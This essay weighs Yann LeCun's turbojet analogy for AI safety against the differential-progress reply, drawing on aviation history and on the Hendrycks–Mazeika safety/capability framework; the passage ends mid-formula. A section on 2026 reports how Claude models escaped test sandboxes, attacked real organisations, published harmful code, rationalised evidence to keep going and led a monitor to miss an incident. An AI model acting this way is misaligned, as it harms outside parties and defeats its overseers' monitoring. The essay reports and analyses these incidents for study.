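# Is AI safety just capabilities engineering? Yann LeCun's turbojet analogy and the differential-progress reply

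## LeCun's claim that AI will be made safe as jet engines were

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and is now executive chairman of a start-up, AMI Labs, and a professor at New York University. For about a decade he has argued that engineers will make advanced AI safe much as they made cars and jet engines safe, by building it, testing it and fixing what goes wrong. Some readers take this to mean that AI safety is "just capabilities engineering", because making the machine work properly also makes it safe. That phrase summarizes several of LeCun's statements and is not a quotation. Its critics often answer with *differential technological development*, the idea that research projects differ in how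 much they advance safety and raw power, so people can choose among them.

In this debate, *general capabilities* means how well an AI system performs across typical tasks such as reasoning, coding and planning. A *safety property* is a feature that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as resistance to misuse or honesty about the system's own actions. *Alignment* is narrower and means making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still do great harm if its user intends harm. *Iterative refinement* is the process LeCun has in mind, in which engineers build a technology, try it at small scale, fix the failures and then widen its use.

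### From the car without brakes to the jet of 1925

LeCun used a car in an early version of the comparison, a half-joking Facebook post from early 2016 that Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. He wrote that a robot takeover would require a whole series of stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can switch off. His point was only that competent engineers do not build such things, and he did not yet mention decades of refinement.

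LeCun began comparing AI safety to aircraft safety in spring 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that much discussion of AI safety was as speculative as a discussion of airliner safety would have been in 1890. He also said that every technology matures through a prototype, a small trial, a limited release, repairs, and then a wider release, at which point government standards are introduced. In an April reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, he likened worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He added that getting AI slightly wrong might hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but would not wipe out humanity. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (Mowshowitz, 2023) quotes his worst case, in which nobody finds a good way to make the systems safe "and we won't deploy them."

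The best-known version of the claim dates from June 2023, when LeCun told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets had not been invented in 1930, and human-level AI had not been invented in 2023. Geo News quoted the end of the remark in *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, where he predicted that AI would become reliable and safe, as turbojets had. TechSpot also reported him saying, "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it."

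A month later, OpenAI announced that it meant to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years. LeCun replied that one cannot just "solve" alignment, any more than one can solve safety for turbojets, cars, rockets or human societies. He wrote that engineering for reliability is always a process of refinement.

In an interview the same year, TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023), he used the comparison against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects the first superintelligent system to escape control if its makers get it even slightly wrong. LeCun said this was like imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. TIME's editors added a note that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. In May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that the field urgently needed to learn to control systems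 much smarter than people, LeCun replied with a version of the comparison set in 1925. In the full text, which Decision Management Community reposted in *Yann LeCun*, he asked for "the beginning of a hint" of a design smarter than a house cat before anyone talks of urgency. He added that long-haul jets became safe through decades of careful engineering, without any "magical recipe for safety".

The year in the analogy varies from 1890 to 1960, and the argument changes with it. The 1960 version is about the foolishness of skipping tests on an aircraft that already exists, while the others are about the foolishness of asking whether a machine is safe before anyone has it. Someone could easily accept one of these arguments and reject the other.

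### Three claims inside the comparison

**LeCun often says that nobody can make a machine safe before it has a design.** How much this matters today depends on his further belief that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are not an early design for human-level AI. If they are an early design, people can already study its safety.

His main technical argument against them is short. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

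$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 500$, that comes to less than one percent. In his Harvard lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun concludes that such models are uncontrollable and that this can't be fixed without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that each token carries the same independent risk and that no later token can repair an earlier mistake. A model that checks its work and backtracks breaks the second assumption. The slides also list reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things LLMs are not good for. LeCun's *World Models* (2026) opens with the question of why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet cannot clear a dinner table. That is still a fair question about robots, but it is a much weaker reason to think that today's systems are too primitive to be worth making safe.

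**Safety comes from iterative refinement.** LeCun says this plainly too, but mentions only in passing the two conditions it depends on. Early failures must be small enough to survive, and developers must hold back a system they cannot fix. A commenter under Mowshowitz's transcript said the disagreement is about these conditions, specifically how much warning people will get and how reliably companies like Meta would stop. That seems right, since someone who expects plenty of warning can accept nearly everything else LeCun says about method.

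The slogan implies that safety is part of what it means for the machine to work, so it cannot be a separate research programme. LeCun does not quite make this claim. He denies that anyone will find a one-off solution to alignment, but alignment could be a separate field without one. Another commenter on Mowshowitz's page reasoned that safety work on LeCun's proposed architecture would resemble the testing and debugging of self-driving cars, and concluded that this is why LeCun treats AI safety as engineering. That inference is reasonable, and the architecture is the best support for the claim that safety cannot be a separate programme.

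### Objective-driven AI

LeCun calls his alternative to language models *objective-driven AI*. He set it out in the slides of a lecture at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), and has changed it little since. A perception module turns sensor data into an abstract summary of the present state of the world. A *world model* takes a state and an imagined action and predicts the next state. A *task cost* measures how far the predicted outcome lies from the goal. *Guardrail costs*, which LeCun wants to be immutable, go up when a predicted state breaks a safety rule. A planner then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total:

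$$a^* = \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \Big[\, C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} G_k(s_t) \Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $f$ is the world model, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the action at that step. The starting state $s_0$ comes from perception, and the later states are predictions. The task cost $C_{\text{task}}$ applies to the final state, while each guardrail cost $G_k$ applies to every state along the way. LeCun points out that this is the same as model predictive control, a standard method in control engineering.

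An example with invented numbers shows why the design appeals to him. A household robot must carry a cup to a table ten metres away, and a toddler is sitting on the floor in between. The task penalty is the distance left, in metres, when time runs out. A single guardrail adds a penalty of 100 for touching a person.

| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total | Total if the world model misses the collision |
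|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight ahead | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Go round the sofa | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With a good world model, the robot goes round the sofa. A single search has found a plan that is both useful and safe, without a safety stage added afterwards. If the world model is poor and does not foresee the collision, the search selects the straight line and the robot walks into the child. Repairing that fault means improving the robot's model of where bodies are and how they move, which will also help it to carry cups and load dishwashers. In a machine of this kind, a large part of safety is competence at prediction, and a team that worked on "safety" while ignoring the world model would be wasting its time.

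LeCun goes further in the MIT slides, claiming that minimising the costs "gives guarantees" and removes the need for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which developers train a model towards the answers that people rate highly. He told TIME that a system with hard-wired objectives could not, by construction, produce an output that violates its guardrails.

The formula does not guarantee quite that much, because a large enough task cost will outweigh any finite penalty. If every other plan left the robot 200 metres short, the planner would choose the one that went through the toddler. To ensure that the robot "cannot" do this, the designer has to treat guardrails as constraints that no plan may break, and the 2026 slides do describe accomplishing a task "subject to safety guardrails". Even then, the constraints apply to the states that the model predicts, which may differ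 from what happens. In the Harvard slides, LeCun lists planning with inaccurate world models and learning cost modules among the unsolved problems.

The cost modules raise a different difficulty. If a cat is asleep behind the sofa, a perfect world model predicts that the robot will step on it, but no guardrail covers cats, so the detour still has a cost of 1 and the robot still takes it. Somebody has to notice the omission and write another $G_k$, because better prediction does not help. Muehlhauser had already raised the general problem in 2016, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a system that optimises an objective will often push whatever the objective leaves out to extreme values. LeCun answers that writing guardrails resembles writing laws, which people have long practised, and is less difficult than others make out. He may be right, but the example shows that even his own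 design separates two kinds of work. Improving $f$ makes the robot both more useful and safer, while improving the $G_k$ makes it safer but does not help it with the cup.

### LeCun's position in 2025 and 2026

LeCun has taken this design with him from Meta to AMI Labs. In 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he thought human-level AI was possible within five to ten years, through architectures other than language models. He was more cautious in an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, where he said that within five years, at the very best, researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path.

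LeCun also came closer to the third claim in his Brown lecture than he had with the turbojet analogy. He said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He called that a very bad way to produce an action and added that "it might be dangerous." On this view, the same flaw makes an agent bad at its job and possibly dangerous. His slides for the lecture list what AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion, wants from its systems, and "controllable and safe" comes last, after memory, reasoning, planning and quick adaptation. The jet engine appears in the slides too, but there LeCun uses a modern turbofan, which carries over a thousand sensors, as an example of a complex system that a world model could learn to predict.

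LeCun relies more on analogy than on mechanism to explain how humans will control AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with Manyika published in the journal *Daedalus*, he says that machines will eventually match humans in every domain, but only after a few conceptual breakthroughs. He expects scientists to direct these machines as a supervisor directs doctoral students, including students cleverer than the supervisor, and says "we will still be their boss." He notes that the comparison is flawed because a doctorate is meant to make the student independent, but he does not address the problem. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he still calls fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because of their effect on teenagers.

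### Narayanan and Kapoor, and Barak

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, like LeCun, see AI as one more technology that engineers and institutions can manage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Their evidence for iterative refinement is better than the turbojet because it comes from AI. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data for the next round, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before. Their account of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis also fits the third claim, since the tool was unsafe because it did not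 work. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been picking up cases that doctors were already treating.

LeCun thinks safety comes from an AI's architecture, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think most of it comes from regulators, organisations that adopt new tools slowly, and a society resilient enough to absorb failures. In LeCun's sequence, governments set standards once a product is ready to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation already slows the riskiest uses and should cover new ones as they appear. They also consider "superintelligence", as people usually conceive it, incoherent, while LeCun has no doubt that machines will surpass human intelligence, so their reassurance doesn't extend to AI as capable as he expects.

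Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, states the third claim most plainly. "Safety and alignment are AI capabilities," he writes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), and they matter more as the stakes rise. He rejects the idea that safety will therefore take care of itself, though he grants it some truth, since an agent that nobody can trust is not much use. He argues that AI changes faster than markets and institutions can adapt. Aviation, his own example, took fifty years to cut its death rate per kilometre about a hundredfold, and he does not think AI will allow that long. He adds that AI has no single outcome to track, like a safe landing, because a general system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

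Barak wants an AI system to obey a detailed specification of constraints while it optimises whatever objective it has, which is close to LeCun's idea of guardrails. Both men compare this to law. LeCun finds the drafting manageable, but Barak says that nobody yet knows how to make a system comply reliably or how to find contradictions in a long specification automatically. He also expects future systems to be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones, so he doubts any safety method that shows no sign of working now and sees no reason to wait for a better design. He proposes that a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power always go to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. Even if safety is a capability like any other, someone has to set that share and defend it.

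## Where the comparison with aviation holds and where it breaks

### How jet engines became reliable

LeCun set the best-known version of his question in 1930, the year the first serious turbojet design appeared. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, filed his patent that January. In a turbojet, a compressor squeezes incoming air, burning fuel heats it, and the hot gas drives a turbine (which turns the compressor) before leaving at the back as a jet. Whittle did not have an engine running until April 1937. Hans von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight, in Germany in August 1939, and Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941.

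The early engines wore out quickly. The Junkers Jumo 004, which powered Germany's Me 262 fighter, lasted roughly 10 to 25 hours, partly because Germany was short of nickel and chromium and Junkers made hot parts from poorer steel. British metallurgists developed nickel alloys that stayed strong at red heat. Engineers later cast blades with internal passages for cooling air, and then learned to grow each blade as a single crystal, which stretches and cracks less under heat. The gas entering a modern airliner engine's turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades, yet the engine can run for well over 10,000 hours before it needs an overhaul.

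Engineers learned things from accidents that they had not learned from ground tests. In January 1989 a Boeing 737 crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people, after a fan blade broke in one engine and the crew shut down the other by mistake. The engine was a more powerful version of an earlier one and had passed its certification tests on the ground. Investigators found that at high power and altitude its fan blades vibrated in a way that those tests had not revealed. Fan blades broke in two more engines of the same type that June.

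The rules for twin-engined airliners show how much engine reliability has improved. From 1953 US regulators kept such aircraft within an hour's flying of an airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended this to two hours in 1985, for engine types with no more than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and to three hours in 1988, for those with no more than about 0.02. For still longer diversions it now requires a rate of 0.01, or one shutdown in 100,000 hours.

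At the three-hour limit, each engine shuts down at a rate of $\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-5}$ per hour. On an eight-hour flight, the chance that one engine stops and the other then stops during a three-hour diversion is about

$$(2 \times 8\lambda) \times 3\lambda = 48\lambda^2 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{-8},$$

or one flight in 50 million. That is only right if the engines fail independently. A flock of geese stopped both engines of an Airbus over New York in 2009, and the FAA tries to prevent a single mechanic from making the same mistake on both engines during one visit.

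### Safety that came with performance, and safety that cost weight

Better turbine materials are the best example for LeCun's argument. A heat-resistant alloy makes an engine both more powerful and less likely to break, so a team pursuing either goal would have wanted it. Even so, the manufacturer has to trade one benefit against the other when using it. As a rule of thumb, a blade's life roughly halves for every 15°C or so of extra metal temperature. Suppose a new alloy lasts as long as the old one while running 30°C hotter. The manufacturer can keep the old temperature and get about four times the life, or raise the temperature by 30°C and get more thrust or better fuel economy with no gain in life. In the Kegworth engine, extra performance brought a new hazard.

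Making the casing around the fan strong enough to pass certification adds weight and contributes nothing to thrust. The manufacturer must show that the engine can lose a fan blade at full speed without throwing debris through the casing, catching fire or tearing loose from its mountings. Manufacturers usually test this by severing a blade with an explosive charge. The heavy discs that hold the blades carry too much energy for any practical casing to contain, so manufacturers set a fixed number of flights after which airlines must scrap them, even if they have no visible cracks. This is expensive, and the reason for it became clear in July 1989, when a fan disc with an undetected crack burst on a United Airlines DC-10, cutting its hydraulic lines. The aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 people died.

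The claim that safety is inseparable from performance does not hold even for jet engines. LeCun could fairly reply that designing a casing is also engineering, and that nobody can size one without knowing the blade's weight and speed. That is a good argument about how and when to do safety work. But a manufacturer that cared only about thrust and fuel would never have fitted the casing. Someone had to want safety for its own sake, and regulators had to stop competitors from saving weight by leaving the casing off.

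### The conditions for learning from failure

The thousands of passenger deaths that TIME's editors pointed out were terrible, but each crash killed at most hundreds of people, and engineers were still there to study the wreckage.

Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligent system might leave nobody to study anything. In their exchange of April 2023, LeCun answered that a sudden jump to superintelligence was impossible. He may be right, but the danger does not depend on a sudden jump. Bengio's 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* describes a slower route, in which an AI that matched the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies and might take the field from human-level to superhuman systems in months. If each round of testing and repair takes half a year, that leaves time for one or two rounds, compared with about eighty years of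 them in aviation.

Engineers also need to see that something has failed and find out why. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near Elba. The airline grounded its fleet, made changes to deal with every cause its engineers could think of, and resumed flights in March. A second Comet broke up two weeks later, bringing the death toll to 56. The airline had carried out every step of iterative refinement except identifying the fault. Investigators found it only after the second crash, when they repeatedly pressurised a whole fuselage in a water tank until the cabin split from metal fatigue.

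Bengio thinks AI is at a disadvantage here because its engineers design how a system learns, not what it does. What it learns is complex and opaque, so hidden intentions are difficult to detect. LeCun's proposed design includes hard-wired guardrails, but Bengio doubts that they are enough. Developers give the system a goal $G$ and an approximate safety specification $S$. This causes no problem if the system can easily achieve $G$ while respecting every reasonable reading of $S$. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and is likely to find readings that follow the letter of $S$ but defeat its purpose. Corporate lawyers already do this with laws, which legislatures then amend. Bengio doubts that people will get many chances to correct a specification if the system is smarter than those lawyers.

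LeCun himself had cited corporate law in the 2023 exchange as proof that humanity knows how to set objectives for entities more intelligent than any individual. Yudkowsky replied that companies are not superhuman in the way that matters. He said that all of Meta's employees with spears could overrun one defender, but that it is not clear they are together more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann. This objection seems fair. Legislatures have more or less kept up with companies because companies think at about the speed and level of the people who regulate them.

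A jet engine does nothing to prevent being switched off, but Russell argued in a 2019 Facebook debate with LeCun that an AI might, even without a survival instinct. Suppose a robot's only objective is to fetch coffee, which is worth 1, and there is a probability $p$ that a human will switch it off first. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected score is $1-p$. If it disables the human, its expected score is 1, so it will do that if it can, however small $p$ is. LeCun replied that only very stupid designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and only incompetent ones would leave no way to add more later. In the example, a safeguard would be a penalty $c$ for disabling the human, and the robot would leave the human alone whenever $c$ is greater than $p$.

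That repair works if the designers think of it. But the ability to add new terms later could also stop the robot from getting the coffee, so the same argument applies to it, and the designers have to protect that ability too. LeCun also told TIME that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and gave orangutans as an example of clever animals without one. This answers people who fear an ambitious machine, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument, because his robot has no ambition.

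Finally, operators must stop when tests fail. LeCun says people will not deploy an unsafe design, and aviation offers some support for this. In 1970 Rolls-Royce found that the light carbon-fibre fan blades of its new RB211 engine shattered in bird-strike tests. Regulators would not have certified the engine with those blades, and the company switched to heavier titanium even though it was already in deep financial trouble. It went into receivership the next year. But after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the type could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its service life. The FAA let it keep flying, and a second crash in March 2019 brought the number of deaths to 346.

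Bengio expects AI companies to behave no better than fossil fuel companies did over the climate, or drug companies before strict regulation. He says that when the risks are very uncertain, developers easily persuade themselves that they will find a good enough solution in time. He accepts part of the aviation comparison, citing the FAA as a regulator with enough freedom to adapt to new risks, but he rejects the assumption that developers will hold back without a regulator.

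### Whether the question is still premature

LeCun argues for waiting because there is no design yet for truly intelligent machines, and in 2023 he told TIME that language models were an "off-ramp" from the road to them. He also said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. By December 2026, language models could nevertheless do a lot. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a model that solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users.) *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that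 Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in a test.

LeCun can still answer that this is the wrong design and that human-level AI will need another. Even if he is right, these systems can already break into computers, so their safety matters whether or not they lead to human-level AI. Earlier safety work may also remain useful under a new design. In 1924 Wilfred Campbell, an engineer at General Electric, published a study of vibration in steam-turbine wheels, which had been breaking in service. Engineers still use his type of diagram to avoid dangerous vibrations in jet-engine blades. So someone in 1930 could have said something useful about turbojet safety by studying steam turbines.

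Safety methods will vary in how well they carry over to new AI architectures. Methods that depend on reading a model's written reasoning may be worthless for an architecture that does not write any, but secure test environments, incident reporting and independent investigation should be useful for almost any design. Bengio also argues against waiting because laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and nobody knows how much time there is.

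### The Claude incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later its competitor Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests, and urged other laboratories to search their records. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

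All four incidents happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository and got into a real security company's database. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Unlike engines that fail independently, copies of a model are likely to make the same mistakes.

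The failures were survivable, but they were hard to detect and took longer to notice than an engine losing a blade. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January and was not discovered until August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The cause was even harder to find. In July Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had decided that this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now said that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. It looked for the source of the biased reasoning in the models' training and found no single root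 cause, though more alignment training reduced the bias in a separate test.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 bear directly on LeCun's idea that safety is largely competence at prediction. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic also reran the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In LeCun's architecture, this looks more like a weak guardrail than a poor world model, and better prediction alone would not have fixed it.

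The models did not resist correction in the way that Russell fears. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned task. Still, one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave the same model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

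Later models did much better. Pogorelec reports a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%. Few safety improvements in aviation have matched that twelvefold drop within months.

A related test called Siren makes the improvement easier to interpret. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes the test, which gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes with something useful left outside. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but the rate at which they go on to misuse what they find has fallen. In *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, written for the Chinese news site DoNews, 杨 (2026) gives that rate as 25.8% for Mythos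 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. Describing the sandbox and its rules in the instructions cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models improved.

The newer models may be better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the change. cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own analysis connected an internal sense of being tested with a substantive choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour,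 or in which direction. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently during emissions tests, but engineers had programmed them to, which nobody did with these models.

LeCun's supporters can reasonably cite the whole episode as support for his analogy. Systems failed while the damage was still limited, their makers investigated and published their findings, and the next versions were far better. Anthropic believes that ordinary engineering would have prevented the four incidents in its September assessment, because none would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Before the incidents, the company had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, much as nobody had tested the Kegworth engine at altitude. It has since added that case to its tests, as aviation does after a crash.

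Critics can point to the same events and ask what would have happened with a more capable system. The tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, the first explanation was wrong, and it is unclear what fixed the problem. METR, an outside evaluator, is investigating under an initial eight-week agreement with Anthropic, whereas air accident investigators have legal powers. AI also has no equivalent of the bird-strike test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment is low, but says Anthropic's judgements about risk thresholds are ultimately "a function of vibes". Anthropic itself says alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and supports a coordinated slowdown of frontier development to allow this.

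I think the critics have the stronger case on the narrow question of whether the conditions for safe trial and error are already in place. The best evidence on whether safety is separable from capability is a comparison in the September assessment. One of the four incidents involved an internal research model that Anthropic rates as roughly equal to Mythos 5 in capabilities. That model tested whether its surroundings were real, eventually realised that they were, and stopped its attack. It usually carried on in reruns, which suggests that stopping was partly luck. But it also admitted its biased reasoning when questioned, which Mythos 5 did not do consistently. The two models had about the same capabilities but differed in a safety property, so something other than capability must have caused the difference.

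## The reply that research projects differ in what they advance

### Changing the order of arrival

The idea of differential technological development is two decades older than the turbojet analogy, and it began as an argument about nanotechnology as much as AI. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) started from the observation that governments probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, because with many independent states and limited surveillance, somebody will evade any ban. This may not matter much for a chemical that damages the ozone layer, since an imperfect ban still prevents most of the harm, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating machines could destroy the biosphere.

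Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He said they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology this means promoting vaccines, sensors and antiviral drugs while delaying biological weapons. Work that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security.

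Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied the idea to AI in 2012. In a passage quoted in a 2020 summary for the research group Convergence Analysis, they recommended that progress on AI safety outpace progress on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI people develop is safe. The summary tentatively suggests that speeding up protective work may often be better than slowing other work, because people resist losing technology and funding.

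It can be hard to decide which technologies are protective. Bostrom included superintelligence in his list of technologies to hurry, because humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and wonders whether opinion follows whichever danger people are discussing. He thinks aircraft safety engineering is a clear case of protective technology, but a missile shield is not, since a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking* describes a simple model, based on survey answers, in which faster AI progress could easily lower the total risk of extreme catastrophe, though other estimates of the same uncertain quantities would reverse the result.

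These doubts concern whole technologies over decades. Answering LeCun requires only the narrower claim that two projects on the same kind of AI system can differ in how much they add to safety and to capability. Researchers can test that claim on existing models.

### Safeguards for the robot and safeguards for everyone else

In his 2019 debate with Russell, LeCun argued that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, so designers must be able to change it and must correct bad effects as they appear. His example, in the transcript *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, was Facebook removing the financial incentive for clickbait.

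A reader of the transcript suggested that an AI would need plenty of safeguards against destroying itself before it could become very capable, so its builders would have experience making safeguards. Another commenter answered with the idea of differential progress. A robot might become more capable by learning not to jump from high places or take itself apart, without learning to protect anything else people value. The commenter accepted that skill in building one kind of safeguard might carry over to the other, but was not comfortable relying on it.

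Anyone who wants LeCun's household robot to deliver the cup will stop it from falling downstairs, but may never think of protecting the cat.

### Models A, B and C

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), the machine-learning researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika accept much of what LeCun says about entanglement. They note that better world models can improve both capability and safety. So can planning further ahead, which lets an agent do harder tasks and may help it avoid steps it cannot undo. Safety work can also raise capabilities. Training a model to please its users tends to make it cleverer, because users prefer clever models, and making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate.

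But greater intelligence also makes a system better at destructive tasks and more useful to people with bad intentions. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. They therefore want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which is possible only if projects advance the two in different proportions.

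They illustrate this with three models. A researcher starts with model A and wants a higher score on some measure of safety. Model B achieves that score with no change in general capabilities, while model C achieves it but is also more generally capable. The extra capability in C is a *capabilities externality*, a side effect of safety work.

Some invented numbers make the comparison easier to follow. Let $x$ be a model's general capabilities and $S$ its safety score, both out of 100. Suppose that models built in the usual way fall on the line

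$$S_{\text{default}} = 20 + 0.5x.$$

Differential safety progress is then the distance above the line, $S - S_{\text{default}}$. The table adds a model D, which is not in the paper.

| Model | Capabilities $x$ | Safety $S$ | Default safety at that capability | Distance above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 55 | 5 |

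Models B, C and D are all ten points safer than A, and their makers could truthfully say so. But anyone who reached a capability of 80 in the usual way would have got C's safety score without working on safety. Model D gains one point of safety for each point of capability, twice the default rate, so half of its safety gain is differential. Hendrycks and Mazeika would count D as an improvement in the balance between safety and capability, though they suggest that more cautious researchers aim for something like B.

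LeCun's supporters could fairly say that ten points of safety are worth having however they come about. The objection is partly about timing. If the rest of the field will reach a capability of 80 next year anyway, C's safety gain would have happened without C. If B's method still adds ten points at that level, it will produce a model that scores 70 for safety. That is far from certain, because a method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one. In a jet engine, a better turbine alloy is roughly like C, and the casing that contains a broken fan blade is like B, except that the casing also reduces performance somewhat.

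The paper's real example is anomaly detection, in which a system flags inputs unlike those it was trained on so that a person can look at them or a fail-safe can take over. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image classifiers by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and by how well they detected anomalies. More accurate ordinary classifiers also tended to detect anomalies better, and this trend gives the level of detection to expect at a given accuracy. A method that raised accuracy left the model no safer than the trend predicted for its new accuracy, but it was possible to improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

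They advise researchers to always measure how far a method advances its safety goal and how far it improves general capabilities, as measured by, for instance, ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. The safety result alone does not show whether the method resembles B or C.

### The *Safetywashing* study of 2024

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika were part of a larger team that tested how closely safety benchmark scores track capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) covered 26 chat models, from a tiny Qwen model to Llama 3 and Mixtral, all far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

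The team first collected the models' results on twelve tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. It put the results on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. Model $i$'s capabilities score is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j z_{ij},$$

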